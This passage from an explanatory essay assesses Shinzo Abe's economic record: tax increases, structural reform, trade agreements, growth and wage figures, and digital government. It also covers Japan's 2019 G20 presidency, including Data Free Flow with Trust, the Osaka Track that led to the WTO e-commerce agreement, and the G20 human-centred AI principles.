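Abe then took money out of the economy by raising the consumption tax from 5 to 8 percent in April 2014, under a law that Noda's government had passed. Households bought early to avoid the increase and cut back afterwards, and real output fell 0.4 percent that fiscal year. The economy levelled off until exports picked up in the second half of 2016. Abe twice postponed the next increase, to 10 percent, which took effect in October 2019.

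Abe tried to soften the effect of the 2019 consumption tax increase. In his *Policy Speech by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe to the 198th Session* (2019), he told the Diet that four-fifths of the revenue from the 2014 increase had gone to repaying debt, and that this time he would spend about ¥2 trillion on free education and other help for younger families. He also promised shopping vouchers, rewards for cashless payments and a lower tax rate on some goods. The economy still contracted sharply in the last quarter of 2019, before the pandemic reached Japan.

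The government raised the tax because public debt was more than twice the size of the economy and the costs of pensions and health care were growing. But the increases worked against the other arrows. Lincoln (2020), in *A Retrospective on Abenomics*, judged that Abe's original policies were well conceived but that he neither coordinated them nor pursued them aggressively.

### Structural reform and trade

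Abe told business leaders in Davos in January 2014 that he would act as a "drill bit" against vested interests, according to the World Economic Forum's *With Deflation Ending, Japan's Abe Moves on Structural Reform* (2014). He promised lower corporate tax, an open electricity market, an end to old rice subsidies, more rights for foreign shareholders and a labour market that let workers move to new industries. He also wanted women to hold 30 percent of top business posts by 2020.

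Abe delivered most of what he had promised companies. The corporate tax rate fell from 38 percent to just under 30 percent by 2018. Households could choose their electricity supplier from 2016. A corporate governance code adopted in 2015 asked listed companies to appoint at least two independent outside directors or explain why they had not. The share of the largest listed companies with two such directors rose from about a fifth in 2014 to more than nine-tenths by 2018.

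Other reforms went less far. The government stopped setting rice production quotas in 2018 but kept paying farmers to grow other crops. Women held only about 15 percent of management posts in 2019, and the government gave up its 2020 deadline for raising that share. In April 2019 Abe opened a visa scheme for up to 340,000 foreign workers over five years, a considerable step for a conservative. Only about 208,000 were in Japan under the scheme at the end of 2023, partly because the country had closed its borders during the pandemic.

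Trade was Abe's clearest success. In 2013 he took Japan into talks on the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), against the wishes of many farmers who supported his party. When President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, Japan led the 11 remaining countries in saving most of the agreement. They suspended 22 provisions, many of them intellectual property rules that Washington had wanted, and the new version took effect on 30 December 2018. A trade agreement with the European Union took effect on 1 February 2019. Under it, the EU cut its 10 percent tariff on Japanese cars in yearly steps, reaching zero in February 2026.

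The Japanese government had estimated that the two agreements would eventually raise GDP by about 1.5 and 1 percent respectively. Those gains are worthwhile but small compared with the growth Abe wanted. Some food exports soon rose. In his *Policy Speech by the Prime Minister to the 201st Session* (2020), Abe told the Diet that beef and rice exports to the EU had risen by about 30 percent in a year.

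### What the growth figures mean

In his speech *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"*, given in Davos on 23 January 2019, Abe said that GDP had grown by 10.9 percent, or $490 billion, during his six years in office, and that two million more women had jobs. That is growth of about 1.7 percent a year. He did not say whether he had adjusted for price changes, but figures from Japan's Cabinet Office suggest strongly that he had not.

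| Fiscal year (from April) | Nominal growth, % | Real growth, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2014 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| 2015 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 2016 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2017 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2018 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Six years, compounded | 10.9 | 6.8 |

Abe's figure matches nominal growth, which includes price increases. Real growth, which excludes them, was 6.8 percent, or about 1.1 percent a year. Abe cannot have used exactly these numbers, because fiscal 2018 still had two months left, but his dollar figure also fits, since nominal GDP rose by about ¥54 trillion, or roughly $490 billion at the exchange rate of early 2019. Converting the increase at that rate makes his record look better, because the yen had lost so much value that Japan's GDP in dollars fell from about $6.3 trillion in 2012 to $5 trillion in 2018. The 13 percent growth he claimed in the 2020 speech must also be nominal.

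He also started from a low point, because Japan was just coming out of a recession when he took office. The Japan Economic Foundation put average real growth in the expansion that followed at 1.2 percent a year up to September 2018, compared with 5.3 percent in the bubble of the late 1980s. This comparison makes the economy look weaker than it was, because Japan's working-age population was shrinking. Real GDP per person of working age rose by about 2 percent a year, a good result by the standards of rich countries, although more people over 65, who are not counted in that group, were also contributing to GDP.

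In 2015, Abe set a goal of raising nominal GDP to ¥600 trillion by around 2020. It first passed that level in 2024, according to the Asia Pacific Institute of Research, by which time prices were rising quickly.

### Jobs, pay and debt

The claim about women was, if anything, an understatement, as nearly 2.9 million more women had jobs in 2018 than in 2012. Abe credited his government's expansion of childcare, which had taken in another 530,000 children in five years. But unemployment fell from 4.3 to 2.4 percent between 2012 and 2018, and employers short of staff would have hired more women in any case. Most of the new jobs women took were part-time or temporary.

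Abe also said that companies had raised wages by 2 percent for five years running. That figure comes from the spring negotiations between large employers and unions, and much of it is routine rises for seniority. Average real wages, which measure what pay can buy, fell by roughly 4 percent between 2012 and 2019, with the sharpest drop in the year of the first tax increase. These data are also flawed, because officials had carried out labour surveys improperly for years. Abe apologised to the Diet for this in January 2019.

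Average pay can fall without workers as a whole becoming poorer. In an example from Himino (2025), *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, one woman goes from working eight hours a day to five, and another returns from leave to work five hours. Together they do the first woman's old job for her old pay. Average pay per worker halves and hourly pay falls by a fifth, but total pay is unchanged. Himino, a deputy governor of the Bank, notes that total real wages grew steadily from 2004 except during the global financial crisis and the pandemic. However, Ueda found that pay had also trailed productivity because workers received a smaller share of national income and imports had become more expensive relative to exports.

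Child poverty fell from 16.3 percent in 2012 to 13.9 percent in 2015. In Davos Abe said this was the first time it had ever fallen, but it had also fallen between 2000 and 2003.

Productivity is the weakest part of the record. Jichisoken, a research institute on local government, cites Cabinet Office estimates that the rate at which the economy could grow without overheating rose only from 0.7 percent in 2012 to 0.9 percent in 2016. Labour went from subtracting 0.2 points to adding 0.2, but the contribution from using labour and capital more efficiently fell from 1.1 points to 0.6. Abe had brought more people into work, but the supply of women and older people who could still take jobs was limited.

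The debt did not come down either. Abe told the Diet in 2020 that annual bond issuance had fallen for eight years, but pandemic spending reversed that within months. He had already postponed his target date for a budget surplus, excluding interest payments, from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025. Gross government debt was still about 235 percent of GDP in March 2025.

### Did monetary easing work?

In December 2024 the Bank published a review of its policies since the late 1990s. Its researchers estimated that large-scale easing had raised the level of GDP by 1.3 to 1.8 percent on average, as Kihara reported for Reuters. They also found that the easing had changed expectations too little to bring inflation to 2 percent. Bloomberg's *Japan stimulus staved off years of deflation BOJ study says* (2024) gives the estimated effect on inflation as up to 0.7 percentage points on average. These estimates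 depend on models of what would have happened otherwise, and the Bank was evaluating its own policies.

Economists quoted in Arab News Japan's *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) thought the Bank had not properly examined the side effects. The Bank owned ¥569 trillion of government bonds by September 2024, more than half of the total. Critics also argue that cheap credit kept unprofitable companies alive, which would help explain the weak productivity. Ueda considers the overall effect positive so far but accepts that the side effects could still grow.

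Lincoln's verdict is simpler. The original goals were 2 percent inflation and 2 percent real growth within two years, and Abe missed both.

Prices began to rise quickly only after Abe left office. Inflation excluding fresh food reached 4 percent in December 2022, as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a weak yen made imports more expensive. The Bank of Japan ended its negative interest rate and yield curve control in March 2024. In September 2026 it raised its main rate to 1.25 percent, the highest in 31 years. On 30 October it announced that underlying inflation had "generally" reached 2 percent, according to Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026). A month later, Ueda said the Bank would consider another increase in December, according to *BOJ to Weigh Further Rate Hikes Including in Dec* (2026).

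Real wages fell in every month of 2025 but rose in each of the first nine months of 2026, and in September were 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Japan's real wages rise 2.2 pct in September* (2026).

Inflation reached the 2 percent target so late that it does not vindicate Abenomics, because expensive imports pushed it there after years of bond buying had failed to. But the imports may not have been enough on their own. An earlier surge in import prices took inflation above 2 percent in 2008, and prices were falling again within a year, although the global financial crisis was a large part of the reason. After 2021 companies were short of workers and had to raise pay, which kept inflation going. Monetary easing probably helped to create that shortage, as did the retirement of the baby boomers, and nobody has convincingly separated the two effects. The Bank of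 Japan's low rates also weakened the yen, which accounts for part of the rise in import prices.

Abe wanted inflation only as a means to faster growth, but growth has not picked up. In October 2026 the Bank of Japan forecast real growth of just 0.7 percent for fiscal 2027.

### Society 5.0 and the AI strategy

Abe increasingly looked to technology to raise productivity, the idea behind his earlier Innovation 25 plan. In January 2016 his cabinet adopted a five-year science plan that introduced "Society 5.0", a human-centred society run on data, AI, connected devices and robotics. The planners meant it to follow societies based on hunting, farming, industry and information. Its projects included self-driving vehicles for elderly people in the countryside and analysis of medical data to detect disease early. In January 2019 Abe told the Diet that achieving Society 5.0 before any other country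 was Japan's growth strategy.

In April 2016 Abe ordered the creation of the AI Technology Strategy Council to coordinate research that three ministries had been funding separately. In March 2017 the council published a plan that prioritized productivity, health care and transport. Under the plan, companies would first use AI within single industries and later share data and services across industries.

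The government's AI Strategy of June 2019 put education first, because Japan had too few people who could build or use these systems. It set annual targets for 2025:

- All of the roughly one million pupils who finish high school would learn basic mathematics, data science and AI.
- All of the roughly 500,000 students who graduate from universities and technical colleges would reach a higher basic level.
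- About 250,000 of those students would be able to apply AI in their own field.
- About 2,000 people would train as experts, including 100 of the very best.

The government made progress on the broad targets. Since 2022, high schools have had to teach a course that includes programming and data, and the subject was added to the national university entrance exam in 2025. The education ministry began accrediting university courses in data science and AI in 2021, and several hundred institutions now offer them. But the number of places on accredited courses is a weak measure of skill. The target for experts is harder to check and mattered more for Japan's ability to compete. Himino remarked in 2025 that the country did not seem to be among the leaders of the IT revolution.

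Abe said in January 2020 that he would begin lifting the ban on driverless vehicles that year, but the law allowing them on public roads took effect only in April 2023.

### Coding lessons and a device for every pupil

Abe told the Diet in 2019 that coding would become a required course in every elementary school. It became compulsory in April 2020, but teachers fit it into mathematics, science and other lessons, so pupils' experience depends heavily on the school.

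In January 2020 Abe promised a computer or tablet for every elementary and junior high school pupil within four years. When the pandemic closed schools that spring, only 5 percent of the affected local education authorities planned live online lessons. The government brought the programme forward and spent about ¥460 billion on it. By the summer of 2021, about 96 percent of local authorities had supplied the devices. Abe's government and its successor kept this promise more fully than any other, and well ahead of schedule. Some schools have used the devices every day and others rarely.

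### Government on paper

Abe promised in 2019 to stop making people attach paper documents to online applications, or submit the same papers several times when they moved house. A year later he promised that every procedure would be online by fiscal 2024 unless it required an in-person identity check. The Japan Research Institute, a think tank, found that people could complete only about 7.5 percent of central government procedures entirely online in 2019. Only about 15 percent of the population held the Individual Number Card, the official digital identity card, in early 2020.

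The weaknesses of Japan's digital government became obvious in spring 2020, when the government offered every resident ¥100,000. People with My Number cards could apply online, but the website accepted mistaken and repeated applications and was not linked to local resident registers, so officials printed the forms and checked them by hand. Dozens of municipalities stopped taking online applications and told residents to apply by post, which was often faster. Doctors were also faxing handwritten reports of Covid-19 cases to health centres, and office workers were travelling in during the state of emergency to stamp documents with personal seals.

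Ministries and municipalities had bought separate systems that could not exchange data. Abe had been in power for more than seven years by then and had not used the authority of his office to make them change, so he bears a good part of the responsibility. His successor, Suga, used that authority to set up the Digital Agency, which opened on 1 September 2021. It had about 600 staff, roughly a third of them from private companies, and controlled much of the central government's spending on computer systems.

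The agency has had mixed results. Nearly four-fifths of the population now hold the identity card, partly because the government offered shopping points worth up to ¥20,000 and decided to replace health insurance cards with it. In 2023 officials admitted that thousands of people's insurance records had been linked to someone else's card. The government did not remove the last rules requiring people to submit data on floppy disks until 2024. Since February 2023, cardholders who are moving have been able to notify their old municipality online, but they must still register at the new one in person.

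## The 2019 G20 presidency and its rules for data and AI

Japan hosted the G20 for the first time in 2019. Abe used the year to seek international rules for the technologies he was relying on at home. He wanted data to cross borders freely and people to remain responsible for what artificial intelligence does.

### What a G20 host can do

In 2019 the G20 consisted of 19 countries and the European Union; the African Union joined in 2023. Finance ministers first met as the G20 in 1999, and national leaders have met since the 2008 financial crisis. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to make law. Members take turns hosting it for a year. The host chooses the priorities, invites guest countries, chairs the meetings and circulates drafts, but every member must agree to any declaration made in the group's name.

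A G20 host that cannot get agreement can publish a statement on its own authority, as Japan did in June 2019 when trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. The G20's *Chairs' Statement* (2019) gave the Japanese chairs' own assessment that many ministers had "serious concerns" about trade tensions.

Those tensions were mainly between the United States and China. President Trump had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods in 2018, and China had retaliated. In May 2019 Trump raised the rate on most of these goods to 25 percent, and his government restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company. In a briefing on the Tsukuba meeting, Foreign Press Center Japan (2019) listed the fact that no country had walked out as one of the meeting's results. It acknowledged that ministers could hardly intervene in the dispute directly.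 Trump and Xi agreed on a truce when they met separately in Osaka on 29 June, but Trump announced more tariffs about a month later.

### Trade, climate and ocean plastic

The Osaka summit of 28–29 June achieved little on trade. In their declaration (G20, 2019), the leaders promised to strive for free and fair trade and to keep their markets open. They did not mention protectionism, because the United States opposed any language on it, according to *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks* (Kanth, 2019). They also agreed that "action is necessary" on how the World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes, but did not say why. The United States was blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which by December had too few members to hear appeals in trade disputes.

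Abe kept the declaration unanimous by letting it record members' disagreement on climate. Supporters of the Paris Agreement reaffirmed their commitment to it, and the United States explained in a separate paragraph why it was leaving. Abe had hoped to shift attention to new technology. In his Davos speech that January, he said Japan aimed to cut the cost of producing hydrogen by at least 90 percent by 2050. The leaders welcomed work on hydrogen but did not adopt his target.

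Abe did better on ocean plastic. The leaders adopted the "Osaka Blue Ocean Vision", which aims to reduce additional plastic pollution of the sea to zero by 2050. It does not cover plastic already in the water, and it lets each country choose its own measures.

### Data Free Flow with Trust

Companies constantly send data abroad. A hotel chain may keep its bookings on servers in another country, and a carmaker in Japan may collect readings from cars in Europe. In 2019, the largest economies regulated these transfers very differently. The United States wanted trade agreements to ban most restrictions on them. The EU let personal data leave only if it would remain well protected, and China required companies to store some kinds of data in China.

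In Davos on 23 January 2019, Abe proposed a way to bring these systems together. According to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he wanted people to remember Osaka as the summit that started "world-wide data governance". Governments would carefully protect personal data, intellectual property and security intelligence, while letting anonymous medical, industrial and traffic data cross borders freely. He called this Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT) and added that it applied to "non-personal data, needless to say". Countries would negotiate the rules at the WTO through a process he named the Osaka Track.

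Abe argued that existing trade rules dealt with goods even though data now drove the economy. He also thought data could reduce inequality, for example by bringing medical care and teaching to villages in sub-Saharan Africa.

Five days later, Abe gave the Diet a broader version that included personal data, which he had left out of the free flow at Davos. He spoke of the "vast amount of personal data" circulating around the world and called for fair and transparent rules to protect privacy and security, under which data would flow freely.

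The Diet version was closer to what Japan was already doing. The revised Trans-Pacific Partnership, which had been in force for less than a month, required its members to let businesses send personal information abroad, with exceptions for legitimate public policy. On the day of the Davos speech, Japan and the EU recognised each other's privacy protections as adequate, which allowed personal data to pass between them. A rule that excluded personal data would have had limited use for businesses, since customer accounts and staff records contain personal data.

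The Tsukuba ministers did not adopt the Davos limit. In their joint statement of 9 June (G20, 2019), they wrote that data flows raise productivity but create problems for privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security. They said governments could make data flow more freely and strengthen trust by dealing with these problems. They also promised to encourage "interoperability", meaning that different national rules work together without being identical. The EU backed the plan for data flows among countries with high levels of protection, according to the EEAS's *EU Member States G20 Digital Economy and Trade Ministerial* (2019).

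The ministers added that "legal frameworks, both domestic and international, should be respected", and the leaders kept this sentence in Osaka. Kanth reports that it met the concerns of China, India and South Africa. It also made DFFT much easier to accept, because a government whose law kept data within the country could endorse DFFT without changing that law.

### The two Osaka declarations

All the G20 leaders endorsed DFFT on 29 June. Paragraph 10 of their declaration supports international discussion of data policy and mentions Japan's Society 5.0. Paragraph 11 repeats the Tsukuba language on data almost word for word. The leaders only "note" the talks on electronic commerce that some WTO members had begun, and they reaffirm a 1998 WTO work programme that is open to every member. The declaration does not mention the Osaka Track.

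Abe had launched the Osaka Track the day before with a smaller group. The *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019) names 24 leaders, representing 17 G20 members and seven guests. They promised to work with the other governments in the e-commerce talks, which 78 WTO members had joined, towards a "high standard agreement", and wanted substantial progress by June 2020. The declaration does not contain the phrase "data free flow with trust" or any promise to let data cross borders, so signing it committed China and Russia to very little.

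Abe sat between Trump and Xi at the launch. Trump praised the free flow of data and warned about the security of 5G networks, a reference to Huawei. Xi said that countries must "individually manage data with order". The Japan Times reported that Japan had downgraded the launch to a secondary event to avoid alienating undecided countries. The digital economy declaration is also missing from *Outcome Documents*, the Japanese foreign ministry's official list of the summit's results.

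### Why India, Indonesia and South Africa stayed out

India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign the digital economy declaration. India and South Africa objected to the process because the WTO normally decides by consensus, and they thought a group negotiating by itself would weaken the other members' power to refuse. They also wanted "policy space", meaning the freedom to build their own digital industries with measures that new trade rules might forbid.

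Both countries also wanted to be able to tax digital imports. Since 1998, WTO members had agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloaded software. Palit's *India ducks Digital Trade Rules at G20* reports that India and South Africa had called for an end to this ban earlier that June. Palit adds that India believed personal data was safest if it stayed in the country.

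Indonesia's main concern was privacy. A foreign ministry official said that countries with more advanced technology might exploit Indonesians' personal data (Anya, 2019, *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns*). Indonesia had not yet passed a data protection law and was still studying how to tax cross-border digital trade. It supported DFFT in the leaders' declaration but was not ready to commit to negotiations.

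The privacy criticism identified a gap in the plan. Abe did not explain in either speech who would decide whether a country was trustworthy, or what would happen if its government misused data after receiving it. China's support for the Osaka Track made these questions harder to avoid.

Palit still thought India was wrong to stay away. Other countries worried about personal data too, and India could have joined the talks, argued for stronger protection and rejected the result if it disliked it. He also pointed out that developing countries were divided. Brazil, Senegal and Vietnam had signed in Osaka, and Laos and Myanmar had joined the WTO talks. His argument was reasonable, but India lost less than he feared, because the negotiators eventually dropped the data-flow rules it opposed.

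### What became of the Osaka Track

Japan, Australia and Singapore led the talks, which continued until July 2024. In October 2023 the United States, the strongest backer of the rules Abe had wanted on free data flows, withdrew its support. President Joe Biden's government said it needed room to regulate technology companies at home.

The participants then asked the WTO to add the finished E-Commerce Agreement to its rulebook, which requires consensus. They failed in February 2025 and again that December. On 28 March 2026, at a WTO conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members therefore adopted interim arrangements for applying the agreement among themselves. The text is in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). (Later counts of 67 appear to include the EU itself as well as its 27 members.)

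The United States did not take part, although the first Trump administration had pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026). Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had also signed the digital economy declaration in Osaka but were not among the 66. India, Indonesia and South Africa stayed out again.

The agreement does not contain the free data flow rule that Abe wanted. No article requires a government to let data leave its territory, and none stops it from demanding that companies store data locally. Under Article 25, parties may restrict transfers of personal data if their law also provides a generally available way to make such transfers. Article 35 allows them to reopen unresolved issues later. The main obligations concern more ordinary parts of digital trade:

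- Parties may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions between one another, though they must review this rule in the fifth year.
- They must have laws protecting the personal data of people who buy and sell online, and must act against online fraud and spam.
- They must generally accept electronic signatures, contracts and invoices as legally valid, and customs offices must accept electronic forms.

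At the same conference, WTO members failed to extend their general ban on duties for electronic transmissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026). This made the first obligation more valuable. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026) cites WTO and OECD research estimating that about $159 billion in trade is lost each year the agreement is not applied.

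The WTO's E-Commerce Agreement takes effect after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so 18 more would be enough. Singapore's ambassador called mid-2027 an "ambitious but feasible target", according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. Switzerland is holding a public consultation on the agreement until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, *WTO*).

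The legal status of the e-commerce deal is still in dispute. At the WTO's General Council in July 2026, Pakistan accepted the content but objected to the use of WTO staff and procedures without the whole membership's consent. India feared this would set a precedent, and the United States said the deal was not a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, had agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives countries' acceptances. She argued that international law allowed this and WTO rules did not prevent it.

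The argument resumed in October, when the United States said she had no authority to act as depositary and the EU disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). If the participants lose this argument, they can still bind themselves by treaty, but they would have to find another depositary and other staff. They have already arranged to settle appeals by arbitration because the WTO's Appellate Body still does not work.

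Japan instead agreed on binding rules for data flows with individual partners. It signed a digital trade agreement with the United States in October 2019, while Abe was in office, and agreed on similar rules with the EU that took effect in July 2024. Abe's phrase, DFFT, is also still used. In 2023 the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies, set up a partnership on DFFT based at the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries.

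### Human-centred AI

Abe spoke most clearly about the ethics of AI in his Diet speech of 28 January 2019, when he said that AI "must be used solely for humans" and that people "must be held responsible for its outcome". He also said that Japan would take the lead in establishing human-centred principles.

Abe said that new technology should leave nobody behind, and his main answer was education. At Davos he had presented AI as a way to improve cities and public services. In these speeches he did not discuss AI weapons, serious accidents or systems that people might be unable to control. He also did not say whether the developer, the company using the system or the official who relied on it should answer for a harmful decision.

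In March, his government gave more detail in its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which is based on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Its seven principles cover human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. Under these principles, people must decide for themselves how to use AI, and nobody should use it to manipulate other people's decisions. Responsibility falls on those who develop, supply or use a system, depending on the problem. The document also warns that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks.

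The G20 text, however, came from the OECD. Its members and several other countries adopted a recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019, which Informa Connect's *OECD Recommendation and G20 Ministerial Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject. The ministers in Tsukuba attached principles drawn from it to their statement less than three weeks later. These G20 (2019) AI Principles ask the people and organisations behind AI systems to do five things:

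- **Benefit people and the planet.** AI should support inclusive growth, reduce inequality and protect the environment.
- **Respect human values and fairness.** This includes human rights, democratic values, privacy and labour rights, with safeguards such as the ability of a person to decide.
- **Be transparent.** People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should be able to challenge the result.
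- **Make systems robust, secure and safe.** Developers and users should manage risks throughout a system's life and keep records that let others trace its data and decisions.
- **Be accountable.** Those responsible for a system should answer for whether it works properly and follows the other principles.

A second part recommends that governments invest in research, widen access to data and computing, and adapt regulation so that companies can test new systems. It also advises them to prepare workers for change and to cooperate on technical standards. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" these recommendations, a weaker form of approval.

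In paragraph 12 of their Osaka declaration, the leaders committed themselves to a human-centred approach and welcomed the "non-binding" principles.

Abe brought the AI principles that the OECD had drafted to a wider group of governments. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not adopted the OECD recommendation, but they accepted the principles through the G20. Japan had encouraged the drafting of such principles since 2016, when Takaichi, then the minister for communications, proposed international guidelines for AI development to the G7.

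Agreement was possible partly because the principles imposed no legal duties. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia could support a text on "democratic values" without changing how they governed. No country has to ratify the principles or submit to inspection, and someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system cannot rely on them in court. Governments have mostly followed them up by comparing policies. The OECD's *Examples of AI* (2020) collected national measures for the next G20 presidency. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* reports that digital ministers later listed more when they reaffirmed the principles.

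G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles in Johannesburg in November 2025, at a summit that the United States boycotted. The principles remain voluntary, but some governments have written similar principles into law. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious, and lets regulators fine those that fail to.
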